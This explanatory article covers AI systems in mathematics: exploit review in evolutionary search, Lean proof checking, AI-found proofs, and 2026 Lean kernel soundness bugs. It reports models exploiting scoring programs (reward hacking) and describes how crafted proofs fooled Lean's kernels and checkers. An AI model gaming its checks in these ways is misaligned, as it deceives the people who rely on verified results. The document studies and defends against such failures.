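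Some loopholes come from changes that make a search easier. Bérczi found that without a smoothly shaped score, a search tends either to stall or to exploit loopholes, so users often give partial credit. One mathematician in the study needed a set of cuts that sliced every edge of a shape, and asked about giving credit for slicing most of them, but warned that slicing 99 per cent is a very different problem from slicing all of them. A developer suggested a high penalty for each missed edge. Another safeguard is to record a separate score for constructions with no violations, so partial successes can guide the search without counting as solutions.

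### Reviewing the winning code

In Vesper, a second agent reads each program after scoring and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring program. The system excludes exploits from the pool of parents. Because the reviewer reads the code, it can catch tricks that nobody foresaw when setting up the run. Ishibashi and colleagues tested this review on the 26-circle problem, with two runs per version and 40 million tokens per run. The table shows the versions in which agents could not search the records of earlier attempts.

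| Model writing the programs | Review | Programs per run | Flagged as exploits | Highest recorded score | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | – | Above 10^10 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

For the runs without review, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded scores above 3 afterwards. With the stronger model, this gave the same best valid score as review did. When agents could search the earlier records, the reviewer flagged 16.6 per cent of the stronger model's programs, and the best score with review was 2.63110, slightly worse than the 2.63599 without it. Review also uses tokens that could have been used to generate more candidates.

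Ishibashi and colleagues argue that one exploit can make the rest of a search almost meaningless. Yet their unreviewed runs found packings as good as those from the reviewed runs, perhaps before the first exploit appeared or on islands it hadn't reached. Circle packing is also an easy case for a score limit, because the area argument rules out any score above 2.877. The limit would still miss a false score of 2.7, and many problems have no known bound close to the best result. Review can help more with those problems, but this experiment didn't test one.

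The reviewer can also be wrong, so the percentages are not exact exploit rates. Vesper used the weaker of the two models as the reviewer, and each flag is only that model's judgement. Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable answers from cheap language models among the loopholes that AlphaEvolve exploited.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but they compared only two models. Thaman's results suggest that training matters too. Of the 13 models in Thaman's study, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, and it used no exploits on the standard tasks. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning. R1-Zero used exploits in 13.9 per cent of runs, compared with 0.6 per cent for V3.

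## Finding proofs with a proof assistant as the checker

FunSearch was poorly suited to theorem proving because a failed proof usually gets no score that a search could improve. Proof assistants ease this problem by checking a proof in small steps, which lets a system see which step failed and why. They also give a search much less opportunity to exploit flaws in the checker, because the same small kernel checks every Lean proof, and people have examined it far more closely than they examine a scoring program written for one problem.

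### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which every expression has a type. The number 5 has the type ℕ, the natural numbers, and Lean rejects a program that supplies text where it needs a number. Lean also treats a mathematical statement as a type, and a proof of it as an expression of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking a type, which compilers do routinely. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls Lean the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians and uses it mainly for Mathlib, its large library of checked mathematics.

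The following Lean code proves that 8,051 is a product of two smaller numbers.

```
theorem composite_8051 :
    ∃ a b : ℕ, a < 8051 ∧ b < 8051 ∧ a * b = 8051 := by
  refine ⟨83, 97, ?_, ?_, ?_⟩
  · norm_num
  · norm_num
  · norm_num
```

The second line is the statement that there are natural numbers a and b, both less than 8,051, whose product is 8,051. The size limits exclude 1 × 8,051. The tactics after `by` are commands that build a proof. The first tactic, `refine`, supplies 83 and 97 and leaves three gaps. Lean displays these as the goals 83 < 8051, 97 < 8051 and 83 * 97 = 8051. The arithmetic tactic `norm_num` then proves each goal.

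Together the tactics produce a proof term, an expression that contains the two numbers and a proof of each of the three facts. The kernel computes the type of this term and compares it with the statement. This check doesn't depend on how the term was produced, so if a faulty tactic produces a bad term, the kernel rejects it. If the first tactic had supplied 96 instead of 97, the third goal would have been 83 * 96 = 8051. The left side is 7,968, so `norm_num` would have failed, and Lean would have reported the line and the goal.

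The kernel rejects a proof that contains a wrong step, although the kernel itself can have bugs and the formal statement can misrepresent the theorem its author had in mind.

### Universal claims with finite proofs

In Lean, the short proof that the sum of two odd numbers is always even looks like this.

```
theorem odd_add_odd (a b : ℕ) :
    (2 * a + 1) + (2 * b + 1) = 2 * (a + b + 1) := by
  ring
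```

The tactic `ring` does the algebra. The resulting proof term is a function that takes any a and b and returns a proof of the equation for those two numbers. The kernel checks the function once, with a and b left as variables.

In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of checking to more than 22 million universal claims about magmas. A magma is any set with an operation ◇ that combines two elements into an element of the set. They took 4,694 simple laws, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, and asked, for every ordered pair, whether all magmas that obey the first law also obey the second.

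Suppose a magma obeys x ◇ x = y ◇ z for all x, y and z. Then x ◇ y = x ◇ x, and x ◇ x = z ◇ w, so x ◇ y = z ◇ w for all x, y, z and w. These two substitutions prove that the first law implies the last in every magma, including infinite ones. Garrett Birkhoff showed that whenever one law implies another, some finite chain of substitutions proves it. But whether such a chain exists is undecidable in general, and there is no general way to tell how long it might be.

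Testing finite multiplication tables would have given wrong answers for at least 820 pairs of laws, because every finite magma that obeys the first law also obeys the second, but some infinite magma doesn't. Lean can check a proof that an infinite magma obeys the first law and breaks the second. By April 2025 the project had settled all 22,028,942 questions in Lean, and about 37 per cent of the implications were true. Only 10,657 of the true ones needed a direct proof, because the rest followed from these by chaining and symmetry. Disproving one implication took several months and more than 4,000 lines of code.

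### AlphaProof's search, one tactic at a time

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, treats proving as a game in which the position is the list of remaining goals and each move is a tactic. Lean either rejects the move or returns the new position. The design follows AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps a position needs, and a tree search explores the promising positions further. When a tactic splits a goal into several, as `refine` does above, the search must prove all of them, so it scores the position by its hardest goal.

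The network improved through reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that lead to reward. Each tactic lowered the score by a point, so shorter proofs scored better. This training needs far more problems than people have written in Lean. The team's paper, which Nature published in November 2025, describes how a language model translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm because the system could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements, and the kernel checked those attempts in the same way.

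For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants, such as special cases, and trained on those before returning to the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into Lean, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest of the contest, which only five contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry system, it scored 28 out of 42 points, which is silver-medal level and one point short of gold. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

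Georgiev and colleagues recount that a year later, a version of Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal level. It wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and people graded them. Many later systems combine the two approaches by using a general-purpose model that reasons in prose and also writes Lean.

### Agents that compile, read the errors and revise

A general-purpose model can write a whole Lean file and work out the details of the search in its own reasoning, which makes the process much like ordinary programming.

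```
repeat:
    the model writes or edits a Lean file
    Lean compiles the file
    if there are errors: add them to the prompt
    if there are gaps: ask the model to fill one
    otherwise: stop
```

A model can leave gaps in a Lean proof by writing `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts with a warning. The model can then outline a long proof as a series of lemmas and prove them one at a time, until the finished file has no gaps, as it must. The number of remaining gaps is a rough measure of the search's progress, though the last gap may contain all the difficulty.

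*Agentic Algorithm Design* (Lehre, 2026) uses such a loop to design algorithms and prove how fast they are. The algorithms look for the best string of bits using only the scores of strings they query one at a time. The model proposes an algorithm, writes it in Lean and defines a potential, a number that measures how far the algorithm is from its goal. It must then prove that the potential falls by enough on average. For example, if the potential starts at 1 and falls by at least 0.001 per step on average, the expected number of steps is at most 1,000. When Lean reports an error, the model retries the stage, and after enough failures it returns to an earlier one.

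Twelve of 15 runs with frontier models ended with a machine-checked bound on the expected running time. On one problem over n-bit strings, the number of queries the new algorithm needs grows no faster than n², while a classical evolutionary algorithm needs exponentially many. When Lehre removed the stages and asked for the algorithm and proof together, the model copied the baseline or left its proof incomplete.

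These bounds hold for every instance of the problem, whereas FunSearch's bin-packing scores measured only how its rules performed on the test instances. The bounds still depend on what the specification counts. Lehre's specification counts queries and ignores any computation between them, and only nine of the 12 bounds are polynomial without relying on this uncounted computation.

### The finite-field Kakeya pipeline

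Many systems find an argument in prose first and formalise it afterwards. This separates two tasks that need different skills, since a Lean proof must include the routine steps that a prose proof can skip.

Georgiev and colleagues combined three Google systems to work on the finite-field Kakeya problem. In three-dimensional space with coordinates modulo a prime p, AlphaEvolve found small sets that contain a line in every direction. Given AlphaEvolve's program, Deep Think proved that the construction and its size formula hold in general. AlphaProof then formalised the proof in Lean.

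The formula p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 can hold only for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 7, for example, it gives 128.5, which cannot be a number of points. An exact formula is possible because the construction depends on which numbers are squares modulo p. Exactly (p + 1)/2 of the p residues are squares, counting zero, and a proof can count the points with elementary algebra.

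The pipeline didn't produce a Lean proof in four dimensions, where Deep Think's formula has an error term. Error terms like this typically come from equations whose number of solutions varies irregularly from prime to prime. For instance, the number of solutions to y² = x³ + x + 1 modulo p differs from p by at most 2√p, but no polynomial in p gives the exact number. Proving such bounds takes much more advanced theory than counting squares, and a formal proof must include any of that theory the library lacks.

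### Aristotle and Erdős problem 728

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, many of them still open. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto used two AI systems to solve number 728. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an argument in prose, and Harmonic's Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. Nat Sothanaphan then translated the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics and described the problem as the first Erdős problem that AI had fully resolved autonomously.

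The problem concerns whole numbers for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a! is the product of the numbers from 1 to a. For example, with a = 5, b = 7 and n = 10, the first product is 604,800 and the second is 7,257,600, exactly 12 times as large. The question is whether a + b can exceed n by an amount that grows like log n, infinitely often. (Erdős's own wording was ambiguous, so people on the website that collects his problems had reconstructed the version he probably intended.)

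The proof takes a = m, b = m + k and n = 2m. The second product divided by the first is then C(2m, m)/C(m + k, k), where C(r, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from r. The remaining step is to find an m for which this ratio is a whole number. Ernst Kummer proved in the nineteenth century that the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. For example, 5 is written 12 in base 3, and 12 + 12 = 101 takes two carries, so 3 divides C(10, 5) = 252 exactly twice. A counting argument shows that, for any large M, some m between M and 2M has enough carries for every relevant prime at once, while C(m + k, k) is not divisible by an unusually high power of any of them.

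The answer is yes, and the AI systems had checked the proof before any specialist had to read it. The method resembles earlier work by Erdős and Carl Pomerance on the same binomial coefficients, so the proof was a modest mathematical advance. But it showed that AI systems could go from an open problem to a checked proof with very little mathematical input from people.

### From ten proofs to hundreds

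In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results found by an internal version of its Astra model. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the same order of work, in which the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. The tokens used to find all ten solutions cost about $2,000.

Formalising a known proof can be a far larger job. In September, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), an internal Anthropic model formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor had proved in the 1990s. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog, had been formalising a different proof. He ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The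 same month, Scientific American reported that an OpenAI model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can predict infinite speeds, and that OpenAI had certified the proof in Lean.

OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was a catalogue of 722 papers on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced a result on roughly 9 per cent. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Most of the results were proofs of general statements, which the model could not have proved by finding a single object, and only 78 were counterexamples. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

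Leech and colleagues put the share of results with a complete formal proof in Lean at 42 per cent. A month later, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) found that around 45 per cent of the papers had some Lean code. It also found that for about 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. Some of this code proved only intermediate results, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did more.

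OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean proof. This is weak evidence that formalisation prevents such errors, because even if Lean made no difference, all three withdrawals would fall among the unformalised papers about one time in six. Another 14 papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

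The best-known formalised result in the catalogue shows that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The function's zeros govern how regularly the primes are spaced. Its nontrivial zeros all lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and mathematicians had never before excluded a strip of constant width from it. The Riemann hypothesis, which was then still open, is the conjecture that these zeros all have real part 1/2.

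### Results of late October and November

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, from 26 October, announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The model found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version followed the next day. The theorem implies the original Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle through every direction. OpenAI described its manuscripts as a form of "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

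The Fourier transform breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. The standard fast method for computing it takes about n log n steps for n data points. The October catalogue included a very slightly faster method, which *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists among its computer science results. A faster method gives only an upper bound on the minimum number of steps, and a proof can add a lower bound.

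On 24 November OpenAI also proved a lower bound. Andreas Maier describes the result in a December 2026 article, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. It applies to linear circuits, which can only add values and multiply them by fixed numbers. The best such circuits need about n√(log n) operations. For about a million points, ignoring constant factors, this is 4.5 million operations instead of 20 million. The Lean proof covers both the existence of a circuit with this operation count and the claim that no linear circuit can use fewer operations, apart from a constant factor.

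Earlier in November, the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with a research system running a non-public Anthropic model. The system found the proof on the third day of its run. The proof shows that for yes-or-no questions, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical computer. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Ambainis, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

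### How mathematicians checked the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November without a paper for experts to go through. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes a four-page note accompanied by Lean source code. In Alpöge's account, summarised in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he steered the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

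The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof. The communities first considered the statement, which was already in Mathlib. Experts in number theory and Lean had examined it there before anyone had a proof.

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
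    s.re = 1 / 2
```

The Riemann hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even numbers are long-known zeros, and the zeta function has no ordinary value at 1.

Dozens of people then compiled the 17 million lines and obtained the same exported proof. The export contains the proof terms but no executable code, so nothing hidden in the source files could interfere with the later checks. To check that the library proved the right theorem, the communities wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that this statement was identical to the one Alpöge had proved.

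Finally, several programs checked the export, including Lean's official kernel and checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. Two of the programs, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal soundness proofs that assume ordinary set theory. These soundness proofs address the possibility that the checked proof exploits a flaw in Lean's logic, which rerunning the official kernel cannot rule out.

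All of this took about a day, which would be very fast for a referee checking a long paper. It showed that the theorem is true but didn't show why it is true. The communities ended their statement by saying they looked forward to work that would explain the new ideas in the proof.

### Language models as proof checkers

More than half of the papers in OpenAI's catalogue had no Lean proof, so a person or a program has to check their written arguments. Many systems use a language model for this. The model can read any argument, including one that relies on theory no library contains, and can suggest a repair. But it can also accept a wrong proof because the proof looks convincing.

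*Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* describes one such system, Google's Aletheia, and what happened when people checked its results. Aletheia's generator, verifier and reviser all use Gemini 3 Deep Think. The generator writes a solution, and the verifier marks it as correct, fixable or critically flawed. The reviser repairs fixable solutions, and the generator starts again on critically flawed ones. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a solution or the budget runs out.

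Aletheia tried 700 open Erdős problems and reported solutions to 212. Mathematicians could reach a clear judgement on 200 of these.

| Human verdict | Solutions | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct only under an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct as intended | 13 | 6.5% |

Nine of the 13 problems in the last row already had solutions in the literature, so four results were new. All 137 wrong solutions had passed the verifier. Using the same model to write and check proofs probably contributed to the verifier's mistakes, because a model that makes an error when writing a proof may make the same error when checking it.

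A proof assistant would have rejected the 137 wrong proofs, provided the formal statements matched the questions Aletheia was answering. It might not have rejected the 50 in the middle row, because those proofs are valid but answer the wrong question. The figures, which date from early 2026, measure how often Aletheia's accepted solutions to very hard problems were wrong. Models have become much better at mathematics since then. On easier problems, where more of the candidates are correct, a considerably smaller share of the solutions accepted by the same verifier would be wrong.

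In Bolzano, an open-source system, experts review the proofs after a model has checked them. In each round, several language models work on a problem in parallel, and another checks their work. Only the checking model can add to the shared file of proofs, which limits how far an error can spread. In *Bolzano*, Balko, Grebík and colleagues (2026) report the system's results on eight problems and judge six of them worth publishing as research. Specialists verified every proof. The first draft for a problem about finding collisions had flaws, so a researcher told the system to keep the construction but change the proof strategy. Four rounds later, it had a mostly complete proof with no significant logical gaps.

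Balko and colleagues write that this approach covers more than formal proof but gives weaker guarantees. They cite a 2025 evaluation of more than 5,000 model-written proofs, in which models did substantially better in prose than in a formal language. That gap has since narrowed, as the Lean proofs of 2026 show. Expert review also takes time from the few people who can do it, which was manageable for eight results but would be much harder for 722 papers.

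## Errors in the proof checker

A Lean proof can save experts from checking an argument line by line, but only if the kernel, the software that checks the proof, is correct. In 2026 people using AI models found several ways to make Lean's kernel accept a proof of a false statement, and one such proof passed two separately written kernels. Lean's developers have repaired these faults, but a single run of the official kernel no longer counts as a careful check of a proof from an untrusted source.

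### What a Lean result rests on

Bugs in most of Lean's code can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever a tactic produces. The trusted base consists of the layers where a bug could let a false theorem through.

| Layer | What it does | Which results depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Checks every step of a proof | All |
| Runtime | Manages memory for the official kernel and for programs written in Lean | Results from those checkers |
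| Arithmetic library | Calculates with very large whole numbers | Proofs that involve such numbers |
| Lean's compiler | Turns Lean code into machine code | Proofs that use compiled code, and results from checkers written in Lean |
| Checking script | Compares statements, lists axioms and runs the kernel | Results that people accept without looking further |

How much errors in the proof checker matter depends on where the proof came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

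### Unfinished proofs and added axioms

Lean's editor shows a blue double tick beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The tick still appears if the proof uses an earlier lemma left unfinished with `sorry`. Lean records each `sorry` as an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof, so running `#print axioms` on the theorem reveals the gap. For a finished proof, the command should list at most Lean's three standard axioms. One makes equivalent statements equal, another is a version of the axiom of choice, and the third allows related objects to be treated as equal.

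A user can add any other axiom in one line. This is a legitimate way to explore the consequences of an unproved conjecture, but if the new axiom contradicts the others, Lean can prove anything. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) lists unfinished steps, unsound axioms and altered theorem statements as common failures in AI-generated proofs. Files with any of these faults can compile, and the paper warns that training a model against a checker that accepts them would teach the model to exploit the checker.

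Listing the axioms a proof uses is a more reliable check than reading compiler messages. In Lean versions before 4.20 (released in June 2025), a reporting bug meant that `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a useful lemma, could leave a goal unproved without the usual warning. The kernel had not accepted a false step, but a system that checked only for errors and warnings would have counted the unfinished proof as a success.

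The list of axioms can be wrong too. In May, Rute (2025) warned on Lean's discussion forum that `#print axioms` was user-interface code and might contain bugs. Lean's developers have since fixed one such bug. According to the Lean Language Reference, the command left out axioms that other axioms referred to, so it could fail to show that a proof relied on the compiler.

A simpler mistake is to leave the file containing the main theorem out of the build, which can then succeed without checking the theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells authors to confirm that the build compiles this file.

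### Trusting compiled code with `native_decide`

Some proofs consist mostly of calculation. Lean's `decide` tactic proves a statement by running a yes-or-no test inside the kernel, which is slow. The `native_decide` tactic compiles the test to machine code, runs it, and adds the answer as an axiom. This can be far faster, but the proof depends on Lean's compiler and on any hand-written replacement code in the libraries.

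*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes an error that Trail of Bits, a security company, found while using GPT-5.6 to test a code-review tool. A function for extracting part of a string behaved differently in Lean's logic and in compiled code. For an extremely large starting position, the logical definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole original string. Combining the two results gives a proof that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any theorem follows from that contradiction. Lean's developers fixed a memory error within about three hours of the report and the remaining mismatch five days after it. The kernel was not at fault, and `#print axioms` listed the extra axiom that the proof relied on.

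According to the Lean Language Reference, each calculation of this kind has had its own named axiom since Lean 4.29, so a reader can now see which calculations in a proof are taken on trust. Earlier versions used one general axiom for all of them.

Avoiding compiled code can take a lot of computing time. A powerful number is one in which every prime factor appears at least twice, such as 8 or 9. Erdős conjectured that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. Mian and Siddique (2026), in *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14*, proved this for numbers below 10^14 without `native_decide`. The kernel checked all the numbers up to 10^8 in one calculation in 12.6 seconds, but ran short of memory at 10^9. They therefore split the full calculation into 3,204 pieces, which took about 30 hours of processor time. Ordinary programs had already searched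 up to 10^22, but the new proof uses only the three standard axioms and doesn't require trust in search code, as those earlier results do.

### Stronger checks for untrusted proofs

Lean's developers recommend progressively stricter checks as the risk of deception grows.

| Check | What it adds | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Double tick | The kernel accepted this theorem's proof | Earlier theorems are complete and their authors honest |
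| Axiom list | Finds unfinished lemmas, custom axioms and compiled calculations | Nobody has tampered with Lean's records |
| lean4checker | Replays stored proofs through the kernel, which catches theorems that skipped it | The stored files are well formed |
| comparator | Catches altered statements and contains hostile code | The trusted statement, the isolation and comparator itself are sound |
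| comparator with several kernels | Catches a bug that affects only some of them | No bug or combination of bugs affects all of them |

To use comparator, a trusted person writes a file containing only the theorem to be proved, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, where hostile code has limited access to the computer. It then exports the proof as text and checks it outside the sandbox. The submitted statement must match the trusted one exactly, including every definition it uses, and the proof may use only permitted axioms.

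Comparator originally relied on Lean's own kernel, so an error in the kernel could defeat all of Comparator's other precautions. Independent kernels address that risk. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) introduced lean4lean, a checker written in Lean itself and the first complete alternative to the official kernel for the current version of Lean. It could check all of Mathlib, though it ran 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official kernel. Writing it in Lean also allowed Carneiro to prove parts of the checker correct.

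A large search also needs a faster checker. Xin and colleagues compared comparator with their own tool, `verify_proof`, on 1,000 real requests. `verify_proof` typically took less than a second and was about 99 times faster at the median. It detects unfinished proofs, unapproved axioms and changed statements, but assumes that every theorem already loaded went through the kernel in the usual way. Such a tool can guide a search, and the slower comparator can then check the final proofs.

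### From January to the first July fix

People who test proof assistants usually look for a proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. A proof of `False` can be used to derive every other statement, including the negation of a true theorem.

In January, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presented a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof placed a corrupted number in Lean's memory, and the kernel's fast arithmetic then gave contradictory answers about the number's size. lean4checker and SafeVerify, another program for checking untrusted proofs, both accepted it. They load Lean's stored files directly into memory, including the corrupted number. Comparator rejected the proof because exporting the number as text and reading it back turned it into an ordinary number.

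SafeVerify's checking script also had a fault. Its developer had meant to ban the type of definition Hanson used, but the script looked for such definitions only after a step that had already removed them. The developer moved the test and published a fix within six hours. In the same discussion, Henrik Böving, who works on comparator, argued that attacks on stored files would remain possible as long as checkers loaded them, which is why comparator treats the files as hostile.

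In March Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search for soundness bugs in several kernels. Claude found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq, and some in independent Lean checkers. It found none in Lean's official kernel, although that kernel had at least one soundness bug at the time.

Patrick Hulin found the first of the July bugs with GPT-5.6 Sol. For one kind of definition, the kernel failed to reject references to a variable nobody had introduced, and the fix added the missing test. The release notes, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, in the Lean Language Reference, explain that exploiting the bug required hostile code running in the same process as the kernel. Such code already had cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The bug did not affect Comparator.

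### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture that contained no unfinished steps.

The error, which was unrelated to the Collatz procedure, was in how the kernel handled nested data types, such as a tree in which each branch holds a list of smaller trees. To process one, the kernel builds a simplified auxiliary type. If a type had a label that its contents never used, this step removed the label before the kernel had checked it. An invalid expression could therefore be used as the label and lead to a proof of `False`. Lean's usual front end would have rejected the expression, but a program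 could bypass the front end and send the definition directly to the kernel.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers proposed a fix an hour later and released it that day in version 4.32.2. The kernel now checks the label before discarding it. The release notes, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, confirm that the bug could be exploited even through comparator, because comparator ran the faulty kernel.

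Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains why in a postmortem that skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Nanoda checked the invalid expression, which the official kernel had skipped because of its position. But the expression extracted a field from a structure, as one might take the first coordinate of a point, and this version of nanoda didn't confirm that the expression named the right type of structure.

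Jeremy Chen had separately reported the nanoda bug, which was fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested another explanation, that models had become capable of finding such bugs at about the same time. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for these data types was adapted from the kernel's.

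VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* rates the bug as medium severity (6.8 out of 10) and lists every earlier version of Lean 4 as affected, so the bug was present when Stérin's search found nothing in March. The advisory also reports that the official kernel, not only nanoda, lacked a test of structure names. If that is right, the two kernels were less independent than de Moura's description of two unrelated bugs suggests.

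### Further fixes in August and September

After the Collatz episode, Lean's developers examined the surrounding code and repaired more faults. *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists one that could get through comparator. Lean sorts types into levels, with logical statements at the lowest, and the kernel sometimes failed to detect that a complicated expression might denote the lowest level. The developers corrected this test and added several others as a precaution. According to the release notes, comparator was not vulnerable to such faults if users also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

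Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove `False`. Lean's developers released fixes on 21 August.

| Fault | Did nanoda have it? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The result of an equality test depended on earlier tests | No | Store each result separately |
| An expression with an unclear type escaped a rule about logical statements | Yes | Reject such expressions |
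| A memory counter overflowed and returned to zero | No | Stop the counter before it overflows |

The first fault involved the kernel's equality test, which never confirmed a false equality but could miss a true one. For example, it might fail to confirm that a = c even though it could confirm that a = b and b = c. The kernel grouped expressions it had found equal, so after confirming those two equalities it would also confirm that a = c. This later answer was correct, but the kernel might already have acted on the earlier failure. A crafted definition used the change in answer to give two parts of the kernel incompatible information. An OpenAI agent wrote two exploits based on this fault, and nanoda rejected both.

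The third fault was in the runtime, which counts the references to each object and frees its memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so it returned to zero after about 4.3 billion references, and the runtime could then free memory that the kernel was still using. An attack needed at least 18 gigabytes of free memory and couldn't affect nanoda, which uses a different runtime.

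The August patch, *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)*, also replaced an old version of GMP, the library that Lean uses for large-number arithmetic. Earlier versions of GMP can return wrong results in rare cases, and the official kernel would rely on those results. The September release, *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*, includes all these repairs and adds safeguards. For example, the kernel now checks the rules it generates for new data types instead of assuming they are right. All three OpenAI exploits needed deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly to people who accept proofs from others.

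### How far independent kernels help

De Moura replied to the Collatz episode that independent kernels still work, because the false proof needed two bugs and one had already been fixed. A current version of nanoda would have rejected the proof. In June, before the July bugs came to light, a talk on Lean's website (2026) had made the general case: "Disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone."

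Checking a proof with two kernels whose faults are independent is a strong protection against accidental errors, which rarely get past both. But a search that tries to exploit the kernels can look for a fault in each and try to build one proof that uses both faults. Its chance of success depends on whether such faults exist and how hard they are to combine, not on how often an ordinary proof would trigger them.

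The second of Selsam's faults is a clearer counterexample than the Collatz case, because the same kind of error let one invalid proof pass both the official kernel and nanoda. Running both would not have exposed it. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean would have rejected the proof, so a third kernel would probably have helped. But neither alternative kernel was safer in both cases, since in the Collatz case lean4lean shared the official kernel's error and an up-to-date nanoda did not.

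In late November, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests kernels, was running 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean accepted none of them, but nine others accepted at least one. Those nine accepted invalid proofs 29 times in total, and six of the nine accepted the same proof. That much overlap would be unlikely if the errors were spread at random over the 97 proofs. Some of the checkers are variants of one another, and people writing separate kernels can also misunderstand the same difficult rule.

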